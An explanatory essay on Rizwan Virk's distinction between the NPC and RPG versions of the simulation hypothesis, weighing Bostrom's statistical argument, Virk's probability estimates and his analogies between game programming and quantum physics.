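# Rizwan Virk's NPC and RPG Versions of the Simulation Hypothesis

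## The two versions and what separates them

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that some system outside our world computes everything we take to be physical. Similar ideas appear in older philosophy, including Plato's cave and Descartes's doubts about the senses. The hypothesis reached a mass audience through the film *The Matrix* (1999), in which an office worker called Neo learns that his city is a program. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a statistical argument with three possible outcomes. He used the name "simulation hypothesis" for only one of them, but people now use it for any way we might be living in a computed world.

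Rizwan Virk came to the subject from the games industry. His family is from Pakistan and he grew up in Detroit, as he says in Into the Impossible's *MIT Simulation Scientist Says The Matrix Is REAL!*, a 2025 podcast interview with the physicist Brian Keating. MIT News lists him as a 1992 graduate. IAI's profile *Rizwan Virk* also lists a Stanford degree, a career in venture capital, and games played by millions of people, including *Tap Fish*. He founded Play Labs @ MIT, a programme at the MIT Media Lab that helps new video-game companies get started. By 2022, according to Scientific American's *Rizwan Virk* author page, he was at Arizona State University. His links to MIT were a degree and a start-up programme, not a research post, but some of the press has overstated them. A headline in Digital Trends' *Are we living in a simulation?* (2019) calls him an "MIT scientist", and Futurism calls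 him an "MIT researcher".

### A game of table tennis

Virk traces his book to an accident in virtual reality. In about 2016, after selling his last game company, he visited a firm in Marin County, across the bay from San Francisco, and tried a table-tennis game on a headset with wires running up to the ceiling. The graphics were poor, he told The Jordan Harbinger Show in 2025. But the physics engine, the software that works out how objects move and collide, was so good that for an instant he forgot where he was. When the game ended he tried to put the paddle down on the table and lean on it. There was no table. The controller fell to the floor and he nearly followed it. (In Scientific American's *The Metaverse Is Coming*, an article of his from 2022, the same game appears as research for a virtual-reality programme he was about to run at MIT.)

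Virk began to wonder how long it would take to build something like the Matrix, and worked out ten stages of technology leading to what he calls the simulation point, when nobody can tell virtual worlds and their characters from real ones. The episode is weak evidence, since it shows only how readily a person's reflexes accept a virtual table. But it does show that his thinking started with a player, whose body was outside the virtual world and could fall over.

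Bayview Books published *The Simulation Hypothesis* in 2019, to coincide with the twentieth anniversary of *The Matrix*. Virk wrote that edition before ChatGPT existed, and he told Into the Impossible that he was predicting where AI would go. Penguin Random House published the second edition in 2025 with about a hundred pages of new material, and describes it as an update for advances in AI and virtual reality.

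### Players, avatars and NPCs

In an online game such as *World of Warcraft*, a player at a keyboard might steer an elf through a forest that many other people are visiting at the same time. The elf is the player's avatar, the character they control inside the game. If the elf stops to buy a sword, the shopkeeper is probably a non-player character, or NPC, whose words and actions the program controls. Virk (2025) explains in *The simulation hypothesis as a new technoscientific religious narrative* that this vocabulary goes back to tabletop games such as *Dungeons & Dragons*. The word "avatar" is older and comes from a Sanskrit word for the descent of a god into bodily form.

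In Virk's RPG version (for "role-playing game"), we are players, conscious beings who exist outside the simulation and live through avatars in it. His usual example is Neo in *The Matrix*, whose body lies in a vat in the real world while a cable into his brain connects him to a character in the simulated city. In the NPC version, everyone in the simulation is a program and has no existence outside it. Virk told The Jordan Harbinger Show that academics and scientists more often mean this version when they talk about simulation theory. Bostrom's "ancestor simulations", in which an advanced civilisation simulates people like its own forebears, fit most naturally here.

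Virk gives a more recent illustration of the NPC version with "Prompt Theory", a series of online clips from 2025 in which AI-generated people discuss whether somebody's typed instructions created them. They mostly deny it. One points to the beauty of the landscape, and a woman says that a date who brings up the theory has no chance. The clips are funny, and they show how an NPC might talk about its situation. They don't show whether such characters have a point of view, but the NPC version requires NPCs to have one, because we do.

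### Mind, body, death and exit

The two versions put the mind in different places. In the NPC version, our thoughts and feelings happen on the simulating computer, so it depends on substrate independence, the assumption that a mind can run on a computer as well as on a brain. The RPG version can do without that assumption because the simulation has to supply only a world and a body, and the mind comes from outside the simulation. It does need a connection good enough to carry a whole life's experience, and some way of making the player forget everything else.

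A player must exist outside the simulation, but not necessarily in a human body. Virk points out that Neo looks the same inside and outside the Matrix because the film-makers wanted to use the same actors, and that people who play fantasy games happily choose to be dwarves. His spring 2019 HackerNoon article, *Do Video Games and the Matrix provide a scientific basis for religious beliefs?*, describes the players as conscious beings, "biological or otherwise". In the RPG version, then, we also exist outside the simulation, but almost nothing is specified about what we are like there. An NPC has no self outside the simulation, only the machine that runs it.

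The two versions differ most in what happens at death. Virk proposes defining "ensoulment", the entry of a soul into a body, in gaming terms, as a player becoming irretrievably linked to an avatar and losing awareness of the world outside, for the length of the session or until the avatar dies. Death in the RPG version would then be something like taking off a headset. Virk illustrates this with an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which the boy Morty puts on a headset and lives the whole life of a man called Roy, including marriage, until Roy dies at fifty-five. Morty wakes about fifteen minutes after he put the headset on and asks for his wife. An NPC has no life outside the simulation to wake up to, so it ends when its program stops, unless whoever runs the computer has kept a copy and chooses to restart it.

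Virk wrote in Scientific American that NPCs could not choose to leave the simulation, while a player's ability to leave early would depend on how the designers had set it up. The designers might forbid exits altogether to keep the world convincing for everyone still inside. Players would therefore not necessarily have a way out like Neo's red pill in The Matrix, and could be as stuck as NPCs for a whole lifetime.

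A player who remembers nothing of the outside and cannot visit it has the same kind of day-to-day experience as a program that was never outside, so introspection cannot reveal which of the two you are. This difficulty affects everything Virk offers as evidence. Evidence for one version over the other has to come from something that would differ between them, perhaps the beginning or end of a life, the numbers of players and programs, or what computers can and cannot do.

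### How the labels settled

Virk drew the distinction from the start but settled on names for the two versions later. In an April 2019 interview with Digital Trends, he said that "in one version" we are all AI on somebody else's computer and that "in another version" we are "player characters" with an existence outside. The HackerNoon article called the player case "the video game version" and the remaining case "the other version". That spring, he also told Vox that the question was whether we are NPCs or PCs, short for player characters. Three years later, in Scientific American, he still contrasted NPCs with players who are "role-playing avatars" and named neither case. By 2025 he regularly used "RPG version" and "NPC version" in interviews and in print.

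Virk credits the two versions to the 2019 book and related articles. One of those articles, the Scientific American piece, makes the distinction but doesn't use the label "RPG version", so he may be dating the idea rather than the words. The distinction dates from 2019, but when the labels were coined is uncertain.

The change did clear up one confusion. "Video game version" was a poor name for the player case, because NPCs appear in video games too. It also made players part of the definition. When Digital Trends asked him to describe the hypothesis, Virk began by saying that the world is a huge online game and "that we are players in this game", and only then mentioned other forms. He was open about this preference, saying in the HackerNoon article that Bostrom's argument seems to fit the all-NPC case and that his own interpretation leans toward the player case.

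### Mixed worlds, and two different scales

Most online games contain both avatars and NPCs, and Virk allows that a simulation could too, so he describes the versions as the two ends of an axis. The axis is most naturally read as a proportion, ranging from a world of only programs to one in which every person has a player.

Much of what Virk says about players assumes a mixed world of players and NPCs. In the HackerNoon article, the NPCs are there to help or hinder the players, so some of the people around us would be NPCs. In Scientific American he goes further and suggests that some of us might be players while most of us, statistically, would be AI characters. He also classifies a demonstration built on the game *The Matrix Awakens* as an example of the NPC version. In it, a player's avatar walks around a city telling AI-driven characters that they live in a simulation. By his own definitions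 that city is mixed, since a player controls one of its inhabitants.

If a simulation can contain both players and NPCs, then even if we learned that ours has players, we would know little about whether any particular person is one.

Virk uses the word "axis" for a second scale, which is easy to confuse with the one from players to NPCs. He told Into the Impossible that at one end of this second scale the video game is only a metaphor for something very complex called reality, and that at the other the world is literally a simulation running on some very advanced computer. This scale measures how literally to take the computer, while the scale from players to NPCs concerns who is inside the simulation. Somebody could believe that a soul enters the body from elsewhere and find the game a helpful image for this, without believing that any machine exists. That view is close to the RPG version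 but far from the literal end. Somebody else could believe that we are programs running on actual hardware. It is easy to find support for the metaphor, but that support should not count as evidence for a computer.

### Four propositions

In the same interview Virk breaks the hypothesis into four propositions, and says that people can accept some without the rest:

1. The world is not physical, and consists of information.
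2. Something is computing that information all the time.
3. Something renders the information for us, so that it appears as solid objects.
4. All of this is some kind of purposeful hoax.

Virk thinks the propositions more or less follow from one another. They do not strictly follow, since the world could consist of information without anybody having set out to fool us. The first three are true of an online game whoever is in it. The forest in *World of Warcraft* consists of data, and servers update it, whether a person or a program is walking through. The words "for us" in the third proposition can cover both players and NPCs, because an NPC with experiences like ours would also have to receive a world that looked solid to it. The proposition can sound as if it favours players because rendering usually means drawing a picture for someone at a screen, and a game has no need to draw pictures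 for its NPC shopkeepers.

The two versions differ on the fourth point, though this does not show which is correct. Players might have agreed to the deception before they entered, as people do when they start a game, but NPCs could not have. The NPCs' world might not even be a hoax in the ordinary sense. Virk suggested to Digital Trends that the makers of a simulation might want to see whether a civilisation destroys itself, and such an experimenter need not care what the subjects believe about their world.

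### What it would mean for how to live

Virk told Vox, in remarks that Futurism quoted, that whether we are NPCs or player characters is "probably the most important question" about the hypothesis, because it bears on our purpose. If we are players, a part of us outside the game may have come here for particular experiences, which he calls quests, after the tasks given to characters in role-playing games. He expects each character to have its own quests, rather than one grand goal for everybody, and some freedom to decide what to do next. The things a person feels called to do, such as writing or designing games, may be a clue to their quests. In the HackerNoon article, both players have to accept a shared quest before their characters meet, so the players would have chosen even a difficult encounter.

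This way of thinking can be consoling. StationLM's *Makes Sense*, a summary of a 2026 podcast conversation, says that people gain a sense of power from treating hardships as quests rather than random suffering, and that they can move out of "NPC mode" and become active players. That may well help somebody through a bad year, but it gives no reason to think the belief is true. "NPC" has also changed its meaning here, from a being with no player to a person living on autopilot. The idea is uglier when applied to other people, because it implies that they signed up for their misery.

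The NPC version seems bleak by comparison. If we are NPCs, we exist to fill out someone else's game or to supply results for someone else's experiment, so it may seem that we do not matter.

Part of the answer comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, whom Virk has interviewed and invited to speak to his class on simulation theory. In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay that shares its title with Virk's book, Chalmers defends three theses: that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real, that we cannot know we are not in one, and that we can live a good life there. None of these requires a player outside the simulation. If Chalmers is right, an NPC's friendships and work are real, and a life built from them can go well. The first thesis is hard to reconcile with Virk's fourth proposition, because a world whose objects are real can hardly be called a hoax.

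It is hard to see why an NPC that feels would matter any less than a player. Nobody worries about the shopkeeper in *World of Warcraft*, but that is because it feels nothing, not because no person controls it. NPCs in today's games lack both feelings and a player, so the word "NPC" implies both. In the NPC version of the hypothesis, we are NPCs, but we still feel pain as much as we did before we heard of the hypothesis.

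If anything, the NPC has the stronger claim to moral concern, because it loses everything it has when it dies, while a player loses only a session. The NPC also never chose a difficult life, as a player may have.

Someone could reply that only players are conscious, because consciousness always comes from outside the simulation, and so NPCs really would be props. But on that view the pure NPC version is false, since each of us can tell that we are conscious. Unfeeling NPCs could exist only in a mixed world, among the people we meet. The view is dangerous in such a world because Virk's simulation point is by definition the stage at which nobody can tell the characters from real people. Anyone who treated a neighbour as a prop would be guessing, and a wrong guess would mean cruelty to somebody who could feel it.

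## Does the statistical argument favour NPCs or players?

If we cannot tell by introspection whether we are players or programs, we might be able to tell by comparing how many there are of each. The best-known argument for the simulation hypothesis is statistical, and Bostrom set it out in "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003). Virk relies heavily on a shortened version of it and concludes more from it than Bostrom does.

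### Bostrom's count

Bostrom argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become "posthuman", meaning advanced enough to run ancestor simulations.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run a significant number of them.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The reasoning comes down to a fraction. Let P be the share of civilisations that become posthuman, I the share of those that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. If each simulation holds about as many people as a real civilisation's early history, then the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is:

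S = (P × I × N) ÷ (P × I × N + 1)

Suppose the only real civilisation runs 999 simulations of its own past, each with the same population as the original. Then P and I are both 1, N is 999, and S is 99.9 per cent.

P and I can be much smaller than that. Suppose only one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman, and only one in a thousand of those is interested, but each interested civilisation runs a billion simulations. P × I × N is then 1,000, and S is still 99.9 per cent. A billion may not even be many. The philosopher Barry Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, quotes Bostrom's estimate that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in less than a ten-millionth of a second. At that speed a billion histories would take under two minutes. So S stays close to 1 unless P or I is close to zero, which is what the first two propositions describe.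 (Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki patched the formula in 2011. It uses one average population for all civilisations, and can fail if those that never simulate anyone are far more populous than those that do.)

The argument depends on substrate independence, because otherwise the simulated people would have no minds and could not be counted as observers. It also depends on a principle of indifference, under which you should spread your belief evenly over a group of observers if you cannot tell which of them you are. If 999 in every 1,000 people with experiences like yours are simulated, you should be 99.9 per cent confident that you are simulated.

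A common reply is that we might be living before anybody has built the simulations. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, answers that simulated people could all say the same, so if everyone made this guess, almost everyone would be wrong.

None of this shows that we are in a simulation. Bostrom says a person can accept the argument and reject the simulation hypothesis, because the argument does not establish which of the three propositions is true.

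### Virk's two options

In Scientific American, Virk says he has simplified Bostrom's possibilities to two. Either no civilisation ever reaches the simulation point and there are no simulations, or at least one reaches it and creates many. This leaves out civilisations that could run simulations but don't, perhaps because they think it cruel or have better uses for their computers. Virk told The Jordan Harbinger Show that if you get to that point, "you're gonna make a lot of simulations". That may be true, but it is an assumption, and Bostrom included his second proposition because we don't know whether such civilisations would do so.

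Virk has a partial defence, because his argument doesn't need our own descendants to run the simulations. He reasons that in a universe billions of years old, some other civilisation can probably build them already. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) argue similarly in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* that if the simulators could be anywhere in the universe, it hardly matters whether humans die out or decide against simulations, since another civilisation may be willing to run them.

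This defence has a drawback. Bostrom considers the argument more solid for ancestor simulations, whose inhabitants resemble the simulators' forebears. It is less clear that anyone should spread belief evenly over observers who differ greatly. An alien civilisation might run a billion worlds with no humans in them, and those worlds would have no bearing on our chances.

Virk also tends to count worlds, whereas Bostrom counts minds. Elon Musk counted worlds too when he said in 2016 that the chance that we are in base reality is "one in billions". Virk points out the difference in his 2025 article on religion and calls Musk's version the "simplified simulation argument". Both methods give the same probability that we are simulated if every world has the same number of minds. But if 999 simulated worlds hold one person each and the real world holds eight billion, then 99.9 per cent of worlds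 are simulated while almost everyone lives in the real one.

The difference matters because the Scientific American article applies the conclusion to both NPCs and players. Its other claim, that most of us would be AI characters, is easier to defend. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, also thinks the statistical argument tends to support a simulation whose inhabitants are wholly simulated, because simulated people are probably easier to make in large numbers than biological people connected to a simulation.

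### Counting players

A computer can make any number of copies of a program, but not of a player. If every avatar has a player, each simulated life needs a conscious being outside the simulation to live it, so the minds inside cannot outnumber the minds outside, however many servers run the simulation.

Time spent playing can add up, since one being might play many lives. We therefore have to count the lives or hours that players spend with their memories of the outside blocked. Players who remember the outside know that they are playing, so they are not in our position. We then compare this count with the unsimulated lives that feel like ours.

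Dainton made a count of this kind in 2002. He distinguished between running a mind on a computer and feeding a controlled hallucination to a living brain. In the second case, somebody in the future might experience a day in our era for a history lesson or for fun, while brain implants supplied false memories. Dainton compared the number of original days with the number of simulated ones. The six billion people alive in 2002 lived just over two trillion days that year, so if future people spend as many days in convincing re-creations of 2002, a given day has about an even chance of being an original. Dainton thought the number of simulated days could easily be far higher. His argument works even if computers can never be conscious, and it is the nearest thing to a statistical argument for the RPG version.

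Virk gives no figures for players, so the ones here are invented to show how the answer depends on how many people play. Suppose that ten billion people live unsimulated lives in something like our century, and that a trillion people live later, when fully immersive games exist. If one in a hundred of the later people plays one whole life set in our century, that makes ten billion played lives, and half of all the lives that feel like ours are played. The share rises to 99 per cent if all the later people do this, and falls to 1 per cent if only one in ten thousand does.

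Session length matters just as much. If all trillion play, but only for a weekend, they spend two trillion days in the game. The original ten billion people, at eighty years each, lived about 292 trillion days. A randomly chosen day would then have less than a 1 per cent chance of being one spent in the game.

The number of worlds doesn't affect this result. The ten billion played lives could share one server or be spread over a million. So the huge numbers in Bostrom's argument don't carry over to the RPG version. A high probability is still possible, but only if a great many people spend a great deal of time playing lives like ours. Virk offers a motive, comparing players who choose hard lives to actors who win Oscars for difficult roles, but we can't infer from a motive how many people would act on it.

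Virk's *Rick and Morty* example suggests how played lives could soon far outnumber original ones. Roy's fifty-five years take Morty about fifteen minutes, and at that rate a player could get through nearly a hundred lives a day. But Morty's brain would have to run about two million times faster than normal, which no living brain could do. If the player's mind moved to faster hardware, the RPG version would need substrate independence after all.

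### Counting in a mixed world

In a mixed world the NPCs come back into the count, if they have minds. Take one unsimulated world of eight billion people and 999 simulated worlds of the same size, and suppose that one in every thousand inhabitants of the simulated worlds has a player. These figures are also invented. The shares of all the conscious minds in these worlds are roughly:

| | If NPCs are conscious | If NPCs feel nothing |
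|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated people | 0.1% | 50% |
| Players | 0.1% | 50% |
| NPCs | 99.8% | none |

If NPCs are conscious, you are almost certainly an NPC in a simulation. If they are not, your own consciousness shows that you are not an NPC, so you are a player if you are in a simulation. The chance that you are in one then falls from 99.9 per cent to about 50 per cent.

The second column is worth taking seriously. Turchin and colleagues point out that if consciousness takes a lot of computing power to simulate and has no practical use, most simulated characters may not have it. They conclude that being conscious would then be evidence of living in the real world, but this overlooks conscious players in a simulation. Bostrom allows that some simulators might simulate only a few important people in full and surround them with characters who aren't conscious.

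Whether an NPC can be conscious depends on whether consciousness is substrate-independent, and philosophers disagree about this. Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that feeling depends on specifically biological processes, such as electrical oscillations in neurons. Chalmers replies that the pattern of activity is probably what matters, and that a computer could reproduce it, but he accepts that the biological view is a serious possibility.

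Virk leans towards players, but he cannot combine that view with the high probability the statistical argument gives to a simulation. If computers can host minds, the count heavily favours NPCs. If they cannot, the NPC version is false, but there are also none of the billions of simulated minds that made a simulation seem so likely.

### Virk's percentages

Virk told Digital Trends in 2019 that the chance we are in a simulation was "somewhere between 50 and 100 percent". In 2025, on The Jordan Harbinger Show, he said it was at least 50 per cent, put it at about 70, and said it would rise to about 99 if we showed we could build simulated worlds ourselves.

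Virk gives two reasons for starting at 50 per cent, and neither is good. The first is that there are two options, no simulations or a billion of them. A lottery ticket also has two possible outcomes, but they aren't equally likely. If every option did deserve an equal share, Bostrom's three options would give the simulation a third, and Virk would have raised that to a half just by leaving one out. The second reason is that we could not tell a simulated world from the physical one. On Bostrom's principle, this means that our confidence that we are simulated should match the proportion of observers who are simulated, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

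The 70 per cent comes from Virk's estimate that we are about 70 per cent of the way to the simulation point. But progress towards a goal is not the same as the probability of reaching it. A climber who is 70 per cent of the way up a mountain may be sure to reach the top, or may be standing under a cliff that nobody can climb. Virk also says that AI has advanced faster than he expected, while implanting memories will take longer. The NPC version requires AI characters and the RPG version requires control over memory, so the progress behind his higher figure mostly supports the NPC version, which he leans away from.

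Virk is at least partly right that technological progress makes the simulation hypothesis more likely. Bostrom agrees that it would become more likely if we came close to technological maturity with no disaster in sight. But so would Bostrom's second proposition, that civilisations able to run simulations choose not to, and Virk leaves this proposition out.

The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, did the calculation more carefully. He combined Bostrom's first two propositions into one hypothesis, that nobody runs such simulations, and set it against the hypothesis that somebody does. He gave each a probability of one half to begin with. If nobody runs simulations, we are certainly in base reality. If somebody runs N of them, our chance of being in base reality is 1 in N + 1. Averaging over the two hypotheses gives:

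Probability of base reality = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

With 999 simulations, the probability that we live in base reality is 50.05 per cent, which leaves 49.95 per cent for a simulation. Adding more simulations brings the second figure closer to 50 per cent but never past it, so the figure Virk gives as a minimum is the upper limit in Kipping's calculation.

Kipping's result depends almost entirely on his starting assumption of a 50 per cent chance that we live in a simulation. He acknowledges that this may be too high, because the simulation hypothesis is the more complicated one. Starting at 10 per cent instead gives a result just under 10 per cent.

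Kipping also finds that if we began producing simulations with conscious inhabitants, it would become very probable that we were simulated ourselves. This looks like Virk's jump to 99 per cent, although Virk requires only that we could run such simulations. But the jump in Kipping's model happens because simulated civilisations run simulations of their own. Suppose base reality runs 1,000 simulations and 100 of those run another 1,000 each. Of the 101 civilisations that run simulations, 100 are simulated, so if we ran one, we would be about 99 per cent likely to be simulated. If no simulated civilisation ever ran a simulation, running one would prove that we were in base reality.

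Bostrom thinks something close to the second case is possible. Simulators might stop their simulated civilisations from using too much computing power, and most of those civilisations would then never run a genuine simulation. So Virk's 99 per cent depends on what the simulators allow, and we know nothing about that.

Bostrom gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but generally declines to name a number, partly because it would suggest more precision than he has. In 2005 he defended a figure on the order of 20 per cent, according to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in the journal *Analysis*. He now says that many of the people who find one of his three propositions obviously true are overconfident, including those who pick the third.

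### Starting from our picture of the world

Bostrom's argument starts from our ordinary picture of the world, in which we live on Earth early in the computer age and our descendants may later run simulations. Some philosophers object that anyone who accepts this picture already knows where they are in it.

If you woke in a room where a sign said that ten people had woken in identical rooms, and that the nine simulated ones all had blue skin, the nine-to-one ratio would give you no reason to think you were simulated if your skin wasn't blue. The same reasoning applies, less obviously, to ancestor simulations. Future historians won't know about the chip in your favourite mug or what you said to your sister this morning, so the people they simulate will have different mugs and conversations. On the ordinary picture, only one person sees exactly what you see, and that person lives before the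 simulations exist.

This seems wrong, because a chipped mug is hardly evidence that you are not simulated. We can repair the argument by comparing whole possible histories instead of people within one history. Before looking at any evidence, we might judge that a history in which your exact mug is simulated is about as likely as one in which it sits in an unsimulated kitchen. But the conclusion then depends on how likely we judge such histories to be, and counting minds was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

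A related worry is that if we are simulated, we can't trust what we think we know about computers, and so can't use it to argue that we are simulated. Bostrom answers that if we are in a simulation, his third proposition is true, and if we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and his argument works. At least one of the three propositions is true either way, but this doesn't make the third any more likely than the other two.

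Virk could accept the repair, which fits the RPG version fairly well because a game world doesn't have to reconstruct anybody's past. Its designers could invent a chipped mug as easily as a dragon. But he would then need an independent reason to think that such a game exists and that enough people play it, and the number of worlds a computer could run doesn't provide one.

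## What game engineering and physics are said to show

Virk looks to physics for an independent reason to think we live in a simulation. Game programmers use many tricks to make a modest computer produce a world that seems enormous, and he thinks nature shows signs of the same tricks.

### How games save work

The most important technique is rendering on demand. In the 1980s, a game like *World of Warcraft* would have seemed impossible because no computer could draw so many pixels in real time. Programmers solved this by drawing only what the player could see. Virk gave the rule as "only render that which is being observed" in a 2019 Vox interview, which C C (2019) excerpted on a science forum in *Why this computer scientist thinks reality might be a video game*. He named *Doom*, a 1990s shooting game, as the first big game to do this.

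Lazy evaluation applies the same principle to any calculation. Suppose one line of a program sets x to 2 to the power of a million. A lazy program stores the instruction and calculates the value only when something needs x, which may never happen.

Caching means keeping a result for reuse. When the first player enters a room in an online game, the server can store its contents so that the next player finds the same furniture. Virk told The Jordan Harbinger Show that the coffee machine behind the studio curtain might not exist until the host looked, although it was probably cached because he was there so often. Mogadishu, Virk said, would not need to exist yet, because the host would have to fly there first.

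In procedural generation, a formula produces the game world. *No Man's Sky*, a space game from 2016, has about 18 quintillion planets, one for each of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of a 64-bit number. That is far more than any team could draw. The formula turns each number into a planet, and the same number always gives the same planet, so the game doesn't have to store them all.

Virk's last example is the crops in *FarmVille*, a farming game once popular on Facebook. If a player is away for two days, the computer does nothing to the farm until she logs in. It then calculates how far the crops have grown. Using a weighted random draw, it may also add to the farm's history that locusts ate half of them while she was away.

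### The matching physics

Virk compares quantum measurement to rendering on demand. In the double-slit experiment, physicists fire particles one at a time at a barrier with two slits. The hits on a screen behind it build up into stripes, a pattern that depends on both slits being open to each particle. If a detector records which slit each particle uses, the stripes vanish. Before the measurement, the particle is in a superposition, a combination of both possibilities. Virk likens a particle in this state to a room that a game has not yet drawn.

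Virk links caching to the agreement between observers about what they see. On Into the Impossible, he compared keeping many people's measurements consistent to keeping players synchronized through a server. He links procedural generation to the size of the universe. We see an apparently endless supply of galaxies, and he asks how we know that a program isn't generating the distant ones as our telescopes improve.

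For the crops, Virk turns to a thought experiment by the physicist John Wheeler. Light leaves a quasar, the bright core of a galaxy, a billion light years away. Halfway to Earth, it meets a massive galaxy whose gravity bends light around both sides, so it can reach us by the left or the right. An astronomer can check which way each particle of light came, or combine the two beams to get stripes that depend on both routes. She chooses when the light arrives, half a billion years after it passed the galaxy.

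Virk concludes that the light's route is settled only when we measure it, and that the past itself may be in superposition until then. He also cites a speech from the 1940s in which Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, talked about choosing between several simultaneous histories. A simulator could save a lot of work by filling in history only when somebody checks.

### Where the comparison fails

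A game can save work by not drawing a room until a player looks at it, because an undrawn room has no effect on anything. In the double-slit experiment, however, both slits influence where a particle can land even when no one measures which slit it goes through. A simulator that ignored this influence until someone looked would produce the wrong pattern of stripes.

Superposition also takes a lot of computation to simulate. An electron's spin, when measured, comes out either up or down, and describing it beforehand takes two numbers, one for each possibility. Two electrons have four joint possibilities, three have eight, and 300 have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. After all 300 are measured, a list of 300 ups and downs is enough. Physicists know shortcuts for many systems, but none that works for every system on an ordinary computer.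 Simulating unobserved particles can therefore take more computation than simulating observed ones, whereas a game needs no computation to leave unobserved scenes undrawn.

A measurement also doesn't need a conscious observer. A detector in an empty room is enough, and so is a stray air molecule that bounces off the particle and carries away information about its path. Virk accepts that people can argue over whether an observer, a measurement or just an interaction is required, and relies on the rule that the universe renders whatever is needed. But if interactions count, the computer would have to render particles deep inside the sun all the time, with nobody there to see them, and would save very little computation.

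Virk says he relies on physicists for the interpretation of quantum mechanics, and he usually starts from the idea that measurement "collapses" many possibilities into one. In the many-worlds interpretation, nothing collapses because every outcome happens in some branch of reality. He thinks that interpretation would also make more sense in a simulation. If the simulation hypothesis fits equally well with collapse and without it, collapse is not evidence that we live in a simulation.

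Wheeler's experiment also has a less exotic reading. Laboratory versions match the predictions of quantum mechanics, but on the usual account the astronomer does not change the past, because the light never had a single route. She chooses what to measure, but the result is random, so she doesn't choose a history. The route also stays undetermined only while nothing records it. Dinosaurs left bones and footprints, so the experiment gives no reason to think that anyone filled in their history later.

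*Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports a more practical objection from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder. She argues that we can't generally leave out small events and still get the large ones right. Climate models work with cells tens of kilometres across, and scientists need real observations to check whatever they substitute for the missing detail. When Jordan Harbinger suggested that nobody needs to compute a storm in Antarctica unless someone is there, Virk agreed. But a storm that nobody sees can still change the weather somewhere else.

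Virk told Vox about computational irreducibility, the idea that some processes can be predicted only by working through every step. He thought this might be evidence for a simulation, but it counts against the comparison with crops in *FarmVille*. The game can skip two days because its crops grow by a simple formula. A simulator that skipped two days of weather would have to compute every missing step as soon as somebody looked outside.

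### Is the Planck length a pixel?

If space came in smallest pieces, like the pixels on a screen, that would be a more direct sign of computing. Virk's candidate for the pixel is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Physicists get it by combining the gravitational constant G, the speed of light c and Planck's constant (here in its reduced form, ħ):

Planck length = √(ħG ÷ c³)

Brian Keating, the physicist who hosts Into the Impossible, objected that the same three constants also give a Planck mass, √(ħc ÷ G), which is about a fifty-thousandth of a gram. Nobody thinks this is the smallest possible mass, and Keating's laboratory easily measures masses a thousand times smaller. So a quantity built from fundamental constants is not necessarily a minimum.

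Virk replied that we can write down half a Planck length but cannot measure one. A game can likewise calculate that a ball has moved half a pixel, but can't show the movement until the ball has moved a whole pixel. This describes well what pixelated space might be like, but it doesn't show that space is pixelated. Particle colliders probe distances of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres, so no experiment has come anywhere near the Planck length. Virk treats the question as open, and says the astronomer Avi Loeb told him of a paper proving that time, at least, has no smallest unit.

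A regular grid has preferred directions, as a chessboard does. In 2014 the physicists Beane, Davoudi and Savage proposed testing for such a grid by looking for these directions in the paths of the most energetic cosmic rays. Bostrom doubts that the test would find anything, because advanced simulators would be unlikely to use such a crude and wasteful method.

Virk also mentions the physicist Jim Gates, who found what look like error-correcting codes in the equations of string theory. Virk describes these codes as a way of compressing data, but they add bits so that a computer can repair a damaged message. And a code in a theory's equations would be evidence about the world only if the theory were true.

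### A computer of unknown power

Superposition takes a lot of computation to simulate, so Virk suggests that the outside computer may be a quantum one. Its basic units, called qubits, can be in superposition, so a few hundred of them could stand in for a few hundred particles. In 2017, Ringel and Kovrizhin showed that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and some of the press reported this as proof that we are not simulated. Bostrom also replies that the computer could be a quantum one. Hossenfelder is unconvinced, because nobody knows how to reproduce general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, on a quantum computer.

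Keating found another problem with rendering only what is needed. The system must keep checking who is looking at what, and checking is a kind of measurement, which should destroy the superpositions. An ordinary computer could avoid this because it can read its own memory without changing anything. A quantum computer can't freely read its qubits, so it would have to keep track of the observers separately.

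Beyond this, Virk says we can only speculate about the world outside the simulation. We would be like Mario trying to discuss the physics of the room where the game console stands.

That may be so, but it weakens his argument. He began by treating quantum mechanics as a sign of a computer that has to limit its computation. If the computer can be as powerful as we like, it has no need to do this, and the resemblance explains nothing.

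It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because no calculation of the resources a simulation would need can count against a machine with unknown physics. Virk replies that we can find an asteroid even though we can't prove that there are none anywhere. His logic is fair, but astronomers know what an asteroid looks like. If the outside world could be anything, it is hard to say what would count as a sign of it. Bostrom's example of decisive evidence is a window popping up in front of you with a message that you live in a simulation.

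The astrophysicist Franco Vazza used the physical link between information and energy to calculate what a simulation would require, in a 2025 paper whose title calls it "(nearly) impossible" that we live in one. Vazza examined three cases: the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a coarse version of the Earth just detailed enough to match observations of high-energy neutrinos, particles that can pass through the planet. Even the coarse Earth would require an astronomical amount of energy or power. Vazza concluded that no universe with physics like ours could simulate this one, though a universe with very different physics might.

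Bostrom replies that critiques like Vazza's assume a fully comprehensive simulation, when the simulator only has to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything wrong. This is a little unfair to Vazza, who did consider less demanding simulations. But even his coarse simulation of Earth computes the physics throughout the planet, whereas Bostrom's simulators could make up a plausible reading for the neutrino detector. Vazza's result is therefore strong only against a simulation that actually computes our physics.

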